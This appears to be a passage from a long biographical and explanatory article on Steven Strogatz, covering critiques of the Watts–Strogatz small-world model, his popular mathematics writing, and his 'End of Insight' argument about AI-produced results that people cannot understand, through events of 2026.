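In the rewired ring, all nodes have roughly the same number of links. Many real networks have hubs, nodes with far more links than the average. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), measured how the number of links varies from node to node in several networks, including the film actors and the power grid. They found that the probability of a node having k links fell off roughly as a power of k:

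P(k) ∝ k^(−γ)

The probability that a node has k links falls roughly as k^(−γ), with γ about 2.3 for the actors and 2.1 for the World Wide Web. If γ is 2, nodes with ten times as many links are only a hundred times rarer. In the Watts–Strogatz model, the probability falls exponentially as k grows, so large hubs are practically absent.

Barabási and Albert attributed hubs to two processes that the rewired ring lacks. Real networks grow, and newcomers prefer to link to nodes that already have many links. In their own model, each new node makes m links, and the chance that it picks an existing node is proportional to the number of links that node already has. A node that joined at time t_i then has on average

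k_i(t) = m (t/t_i)^0.5

links at time t. The hundredth node to join therefore has ten times its original number of links by the time the network has 10,000 nodes. The resulting distribution is a power law with γ = 3. When they removed the preference for well-linked nodes, the power law disappeared, and when they stopped the growth, it did not last.

Barabási and Albert's evidence is uneven. The power grid has only 4,941 nodes, and they conceded that its power law, with γ of about 4, covers a less prominent range. Their model also produces too little clustering. Tuzhilin (2025), in *New centrality measure*, tested both models against real networks using a new score for individual nodes, which in one form behaves much like the clustering coefficient. The distribution of scores distinguished the real networks from those generated by the Watts–Strogatz model, the Barabási–Albert model, and a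 third model. Therefore, neither the combination of high clustering and short paths nor the presence of hubs is enough to make an artificial network resemble a real one.

### Short paths that nobody can find

Milgram's volunteers had no map of American friendships, so at each step they guessed which acquaintance was closer to the stockbroker. The folders that reached him had followed short chains found this way. In 2000 Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, proved that this method cannot work well in a network with uniformly random shortcuts.

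Kleinberg placed people on an n-by-n square grid and gave each person links to their nearest neighbours and one long-range link. The chance that the long-range link goes to a particular person at distance r is proportional to r^(−α). Whoever holds the message knows where the target is, but not the long-range links of people the message has not yet reached. With α = 0, distance does not affect the long-range links, as in the Watts–Strogatz model. Short paths exist, but any method of finding them takes a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n^(2/3). If the grid becomes 1,000 times wider, this minimum becomes 100 times larger.

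Passing the message to the contact who lives nearest the target is fast only at α = 2. At that value, the chance of a link to any one person falls as the square of the distance, but the number of people at roughly that distance grows as the square, so long links are about equally likely to span a street, a town or a country. At every stage, the person holding the message has roughly a 1 in log n chance of having a link that halves the remaining distance. Finding such a link takes about log n steps, and reaching the target takes about log n halvings, so the total number of steps grows only as (log n)².

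Travers and Milgram's results fit this account, since their volunteers had clues to follow. Chains that approached the stockbroker through his business contacts averaged 4.6 intermediaries, compared with 6.1 for those that went through his home town. Kleinberg's result does not affect the epidemic simulation, because a disease spreads along every available link, so its spread does not depend on finding the right one. Strogatz accepts the distinction for people, and told Undiscovered that being a few steps from someone is different from being able to influence them.

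### The dispute over brains

The 1998 paper did not define how much clustering a network needs to count as a small world. Researchers later adopted an index that *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain* gives as

σ = (C/C_rand) / (L/L_rand)

where C_rand and L_rand are the values for comparable random graphs. Any network with σ above 1 formally qualifies, which is a low bar. The index also depends heavily on size, because C_rand shrinks as a sparse network grows. By the figures in the table above, σ is about 5 for the worm, 11 for the power grid and 2,400 for the actors. The grid scores higher than the worm even though its paths are much further from random.

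The opposite weakness appears in brain networks, because maps of the links between brain regions can be very dense. Hilgetag and Goulas (2015), in *Is the brain really a small-world network?*, point to data on the macaque cortex in which more than 60% of the possible links exist, and clustering and path length are no different from those of matched random networks. Hilgetag had described the brain as a small world 15 years earlier. *The fractal brain*, a 2022 review, puts the proportion of links at about 66% for the macaque and 97% for the mouse. A random graph with 66% of the possible links has a C of about 0.66, and since C cannot exceed 1, no network of that density can have more than about one and a half times the clustering of a random one.

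One response is to weight links by their strength, since some connections in the brain contain a handful of fibres and others more than 100,000. *Small Worldness in Dense and Weighted Connectomes* (2016) reports that a human brain network with about half of all possible links showed no small-world structure when every link counted equally. When the links were weighted, the small-world index was above 3.5 at every density tested. The scans used to make such maps probably introduce many false links, and weighting reduces their influence but does not remove them.

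Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2016), in *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks*, changed the comparison as well. They measured how far a network's clustering falls short of a regular lattice's, and how far its path length exceeds a random graph's:

φ = 1 − √((Δ_C² + Δ_L²)/2)

Here Δ_C is the shortfall in clustering and Δ_L the excess in path length, each as a fraction of the gap between the lattice and the random graph. A perfect small world has a φ of 1, while a pure lattice and a pure random graph both score 0.29. Most of the brain networks they tested scored above 0.6, their suggested threshold. The *C. elegans* network with unweighted links, the form Watts and Strogatz had analyzed, scored lowest, just under the threshold. Because the threshold was chosen for convenience, the network can still count as a small world, but it is a weaker example than the original comparison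 suggested.

Hilgetag and Goulas raise a more basic objection, which better measurement of C and L would not resolve. They think the brain is probably made of modules within modules, with few links between the largest ones. In such a network, which they call a "large world", the number of cells within reach may grow much more slowly with each step than in a rewired ring, leaving some parts relatively hard to reach. This could help sustain activity without letting it spread everywhere. Nobody has a complete map of a mammal's brain cells to test the idea on. A large world can also have high clustering and fairly short paths, so the small-world label may be correct for many brain networks but leave out the structure that matters most to how they work.

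### Influence

Girvan writes in *How the Small-World Model Transformed How We Think about Connectivity* that many people credit the 1998 paper with igniting network science. Strogatz's website lists it as the sixth most cited physics paper of 1998–2008 and, as of 17 October 2014, the 63rd most cited research article of all time. In March 2026 the site listed more than 50,000 citations, based on Google Scholar. A Santa Fe Institute catalogue entry for Watts and Strogatz's paper listed 32,836 in April 2024. Two years of new citations may explain part of the difference, but databases also differ in which publications they count.

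Citation counts include every reference to a paper, whatever the reason for it. Barabási and Albert, Kleinberg, and Hilgetag and Goulas all cite this one to point out something it lacks. Many others cite it because they need a convenient test network. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), for example, uses the model to study how norms spread, with a small-world range of *p* from about 1/*n* to about 0.1.

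Mathematicians are also still studying the model's properties. Alimohammadi, Isik and Saberi proved in *Local Limits of Small World Networks* (2025) that as the ring grows, the part of the network within any fixed number of steps of a randomly chosen node comes to resemble the same part of a particular infinite random graph, which is easier to analyze than the rewired ring. *Limiting spectral distribution for the adjacency matrix of the Watts-Strogatz random graph* (2026) deals with the eigenvalues of the matrix that records which nodes are linked.

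## Writing for the public, and the argument about AI and understanding

### Columns, books and podcasts

In 2010 Strogatz wrote a weekly series for The New York Times that began with counting and ended with infinite sets. He meant it for adults who had lost touch with mathematics, and the early columns required almost no prior knowledge. The series appears as "Elements of Math" in the list of Strogatz's *Essays*. He expanded the columns into a book, *The Joy of x* (2012), and wrote two more series for the Times, "Me, Myself and Math" in 2012 and "Math, Revealed" in 2025.

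His first popular book, *Sync* (2003), describes research on synchronization, including his own. *The Calculus of Friendship* (2009) draws on about thirty years of letters in which he and his school calculus teacher, Don Joffray, sent each other problems. *Infinite Powers* (2019) is a history of calculus organized around the idea of cutting a hard problem into infinitely many easy pieces, solving those, and adding up the answers. It was a Times bestseller and was shortlisted for the Royal Society Science Book Prize, according to the National Math Festival's *Dr. Steven Strogatz*.

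"Einstein's First Proof", an essay he wrote for The New Yorker in 2015, is a good example of how he explains things. The proof is of Pythagoras's theorem, and Strogatz credits it to Einstein as a boy. Take a right-angled triangle with short sides a and b and long side c, and draw a line from the right angle to the long side, meeting it squarely. The line cuts the triangle into two smaller ones with the same angles as the original, and their longest sides are a and b. Triangles of the same shape always fill the same fraction, f, of the square on their longest side. Since the two small triangles together make up the large one,

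fa² + fb² = fc²

and dividing by f leaves the theorem. If the sides are 3, 4 and 5, f is 0.24, and the small triangles have areas of 2.16 and 3.84, which add up to 6, the area of the whole. The algebra takes one line, and a reader who has drawn the picture can see why the theorem has to be true.

On radio and podcasts, Strogatz is usually the interviewer. He interviewed scientists and mathematicians about their working lives on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of x*. Its successor, *The Joy of Why*, began in 2022, and the astrophysicist Janna Levin later joined him as co-host. In a 2025 episode, Strogatz and the mathematician Yang-Hui He discussed the tension between rigour and intuition, and what AI might do to geometry.

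This work has won recognition from scientific institutions as well as from readers. Strogatz won the Lewis Thomas Prize for Writing about Science in 2015. He later received the National Academies' Schmidt award, which his publisher, Hachette, calls the top American prize for science communication.

### AlphaZero and "The End of Insight"

The Einstein proof provides what Strogatz calls insight, which means understanding why a result is true, not just that it is true. For about twenty years he has argued that computers may end the age of human insight.

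In December 2018 he applied the argument to AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game, whereas its predecessor, AlphaGo, had needed some human guidance. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself and used the results to adjust a neural network that estimated how promising each move was and who was likely to win. It mastered chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) this way. Fortune (2018) reported that it beat the best-known chess and shogi programs.

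People could admire AlphaZero's games. Chess players traditionally give each piece a value and try to stay ahead on the total. According to DeepMind, AlphaZero seemed to put less weight on the total and more on keeping its own pieces active and restricting its opponent's. Strogatz's essay in the Times, "One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine", had a subtitle that referred to "a new age of insight—one that, for humans, may not last long".

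He had made the gloomier half of that forecast long before AlphaZero. For *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), Edge asked more than a hundred scientists and writers for an idea that was dangerous because it might be true. Strogatz answered with a short essay, "The End of Insight". As Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Rise of the Machines* summarizes it, people lived for most of history in superstition and ignorance, then learned to explain the world through mathematics, and are now entering a third period in which "the window is closing". He thought insight was already being lost at the frontiers of mathematics and that the loss would spread to physics, biology and the social sciences. People would have to accept scientific findings without knowing why they were true, which he compared to living under political or religious authority.

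Computer-assisted proofs were the obvious evidence in 2006. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Its 1976 proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, far too many for a person to take in. The Dish's *When Computers Outsmart Us* (2013) quotes Samuel Arbesman, who took up Strogatz's phrase and pointed to theorems that mathematicians know to be correct although no one person understands the whole proof.

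Strogatz's reasons come partly from his own field. In *Who Cares About Fireflies?*, a talk that predates the essay, he observed that the great successes of mathematical physics mostly involved linear problems. Researchers understand nonlinear systems with three or four variables, but a brain or an ecosystem has millions. They can simulate such a system on a computer, but he thought this wasn't very different from watching the real thing. He wondered then whether understanding was "overrated", and whether it might be enough for computers to help people control diseases and avoid ecological disasters.

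In Radiolab's *Limits of Science* (2010), he sounded sadder about it. He sent the hosts to see his Cornell colleagues Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt, who had written a program called Eureqa that searched for equations to fit data. Lipson and Schmidt gave it measurements of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which moves chaotically, and had it search for a quantity that stayed constant during the motion. After about a day, Eureqa had produced a basic law of mechanics, though nobody had given it any physics.

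Physicists already understood that law. The case that supports Strogatz came from Gurol Suel, a biologist who sent Lipson data on the inner workings of a bacterium. Eureqa returned two equations that fitted the data and correctly predicted new measurements. Neither Suel nor Lipson could work out what the equations meant, and they felt they could not publish them without an explanation. Strogatz said that if this became normal, people would be bystanders "listening to the oracle", and that the time when people could know why things were true might turn out to be "only a moment".

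### Can a correct answer stay beyond us?

Strogatz's argument depends on computers producing correct results, some of which people cannot understand, so that people end up consulting the machines as oracles. Correctness used to be the easiest part of this argument to doubt. The mathematician Daniel Litt looked through the papers posted in September 2025 on the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem with a million-dollar prize, and reported that eleven of about twelve were, as far as he could tell, AI-generated nonsense.

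Litt was speaking in Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), broadcast in March, alongside Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University. Riehl recommended dealing with bad proofs by using proof assistants, programs written by human experts that check an argument line by line and flag any gap. She said that if an AI's proof is too hard for people to follow and exists only in ordinary language, there is a case for throwing it in the garbage and asking for a version that a proof assistant can check. This deals with the problem of trust, but it also makes Strogatz's scenario more plausible. Because a proof assistant can certify a proof that no person has understood, mathematicians could have excellent reasons to believe an oracle without understanding its proofs.

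The programme's host played a clip of Strogatz from the previous year, in which he said that "the days when we will understand math may be numbered". Riehl agreed completely that an oracle would be unsatisfactory, but she thought mathematicians would look for more illuminating proofs of a machine's theorems, as they already do when a proof fails to explain its conclusion. They honour people for finding new proofs of old theorems almost as much as for proving new ones.

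Litt doubted that the results would be incomprehensible. He asked why an AI tool that can prove an impressive theorem shouldn't also be able to explain it very well. He was confident that with enough motivation he could understand any mathematics a computer produced.

Both replies depend on there being an explanation short enough to follow. Some true statements might have only long proofs with no simple idea behind them, in which case neither a patient mathematician nor a talented machine teacher could produce a short one. But Strogatz has not shown that important theorems are like this, and ordinary experience supports Litt and Riehl, since mathematicians have often found simpler proofs of results first proved by brute force.

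Suel held a similar view in 2010. He expected that simple principles would eventually be found behind even the most complicated processes, and said he would be happy to have reached them with a robot's help. His own equations offer some support for this. Lipson told Cornell Alumni Magazine that after three years of struggling with them he might just have found out what they meant. If so, then even the best example of an answer without insight did lead to insight, only later. Still, three years is a long time to spend on two equations, and a program can produce new ones much faster.

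Perceiving Wholes (2006), a blog that responded to "The End of Insight" within weeks, questioned whether a delay in understanding would be so bad. It pointed out that other sciences usually start with facts and look for explanations afterwards. People knew that rocks fell long before they had a theory of gravity. Mathematics had been unusual because its facts came with proofs, and computers might make it more like the other sciences. The blog also argued that computers could only test conjectures that people had thought of, which left plenty of room for human insight. Riehl made a more cautious version of this point in March 2026, when she said she had seen no examples of AI proposing problems or new mathematical worlds to explore.

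Chess allows a more direct test, because AlphaZero is stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied whether experts could learn something from AlphaZero that people did not already know. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to particular ways of choosing a move. They discarded patterns that also showed up in human games, and kept only those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Then they collected chess positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

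Four grandmasters solved a set of puzzles unaided, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in all. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

All four improved, and Schut and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. But the numbers are very small. If the puzzles were split evenly between the phases, the last player's gain amounts to one extra puzzle out of 16. The study compared each player only with their own earlier score, so practice or slightly easier puzzles could account for some of the improvement. The selection of concepts matters even more for Strogatz's argument, because Schut and colleagues kept only those that a weaker program could learn, which excluded the ones most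 likely to be too hard for a human student. Their result is good evidence that some superhuman knowledge can be taught to people, but it doesn't show how much.

There are signs that the unteachable part could be large. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They tested how well they could detect familiar human ideas, such as control of the centre, at successive layers of its neural network. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. The program's representation of a position therefore becomes less like ours in the deeper layers, though a person might still learn to understand it. In a conversation with Levin on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, Strogatz said that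 we have a lot to learn about intelligences other than that of adult humans, including those of animals.

### The events of 2026

When Litt replied to Strogatz in March, he knew of about three problems from a well-known collection, the Erdős problems, that AI had solved entirely on its own. He called the solutions exciting but saw nothing revolutionary yet. Within months the question had become urgent for the whole profession.

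On July 26 Strogatz and Levin recorded an episode before an audience at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. Their guests were Akshay Venkatesh, Alex Kontorovich and Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society. The central question, according to Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), was what mathematicians really value about doing mathematics. If machines are about to take over solving problems, the answer determines how much would be lost.

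On September 8 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. The equations are nonlinear, so the problem is close to Strogatz's own field. Two weeks later he and Alex Townsend, his collaborator on synchronizing networks, published an essay in the Times titled "Mathematics Isn't Just a Game to Let A.I. Solve. History Shows Why". On October 6 the Times reported that OpenAI had released findings on 377 more problems. Radiolab's *Math Vs Machine* (2026) came out three days later, and in it Strogatz again wondered whether the window was closing on people's effort to understand the world. He had used the same image on the programme sixteen years earlier, citing a pair of equations about a bacterium as evidence.

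Strogatz and Townsend had by then written a book on the subject, *Big Math*, which argues that a few fairly simple tools, such as matrices, networks and optimization, now run much of modern life, from search engines and package deliveries to chatbots. Mathematicians invented these tools and for a long time understood what they did with them. The difficulty began when computers applied them to enormous systems. This claim is broader than the one in "The End of Insight", which was mainly about proofs. It also describes a different mystery, because every individual step is familiar and we fail to understand only the combined effect of a vast number of steps. The website's page for the book quotes warm praise from other science writers, including Melanie Mitchell and Sean Carroll, but these endorsements are promotional.

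The book has a hopeful side too. An excerpt in Science Friday's *‘Big Math’ is here, and humans can shape its potential* (2026) tells the story of Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT who learned in 2014, at 43, that she had breast cancer. She asked her doctors what usually happened to patients like her at their hospital, but nobody could tell her because no one had connected the records. After her treatment she offered to analyze hospital data for free and was politely turned away. She kept thinking that, since most breast cancers grow slowly and many women over forty have a mammogram every year, the early signs ought to be in the images long before a radiologist can see them. Barzilay and her colleagues later developed a deep-learning system that estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from a mammogram.

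Strogatz and Townsend introduce the person and her problem before the mathematics, much as Strogatz does in his columns. The example also relates to his old suggestion that control without understanding might be enough. Researchers can check a risk estimate against who later develops cancer, even if they can't say which features of the image produced the estimate. That may reasonably satisfy a patient, but it would not satisfy a mathematician who wanted to know why a theorem is true.

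Mathematicians reacted very differently to the autumn's results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reported grief, anger and a desperate search for new ideas. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, described its author as "extremely excited" about the future of the field but acknowledged that many colleagues were upset. In October, Strogatz told the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, that he was exhilarated on some days and disoriented on others, and that there was "enormous grief". He had cried during an interview with WIRED a few weeks earlier.

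To explain why, he talked about Archimedes, who wrote to the mathematician Eratosthenes that later discoverers would add to the theorems he had found. Strogatz feels that the letter is addressed to people like him. Archimedes left what he could not solve to others who would build on his work, and mathematicians have done the same for each other ever since. Losing a part in this work is different from the loss of insight Strogatz described in 2006, and Litt's machine that explains its proofs would restore only the insight.

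Strogatz acknowledged to Thompson that critics deride mathematicians as a guild defending its privileges. He also compared mathematics to Wimbledon, with its white clothes and good manners, and the AI companies to the US Open, which is brasher but more democratic. Thompson's example of the democratic side is Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China who used ChatGPT to prove Crouzeix's conjecture, a statement about how large a function of a matrix can be. Professional mathematicians had failed to prove it for decades. Several of them have since examined the proof and found that it works, so in this case, at least, people could follow a proof that AI had helped to find.

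On December 1 Strogatz was a guest on KQED's *Has AI Changed the Field of Mathematics Forever?* (2026), a radio discussion prompted by AI results on the Navier–Stokes problem, the Riemann hypothesis and the Yang–Mills existence problem. He appeared with two graduate students, Henry Bosch of Stanford and Hanna Mularczyk of MIT, who had helped survey young mathematicians about AI. Strogatz's generation had expected to leave its unsolved problems to young mathematicians like them, and the two were asked what careers they could still expect.
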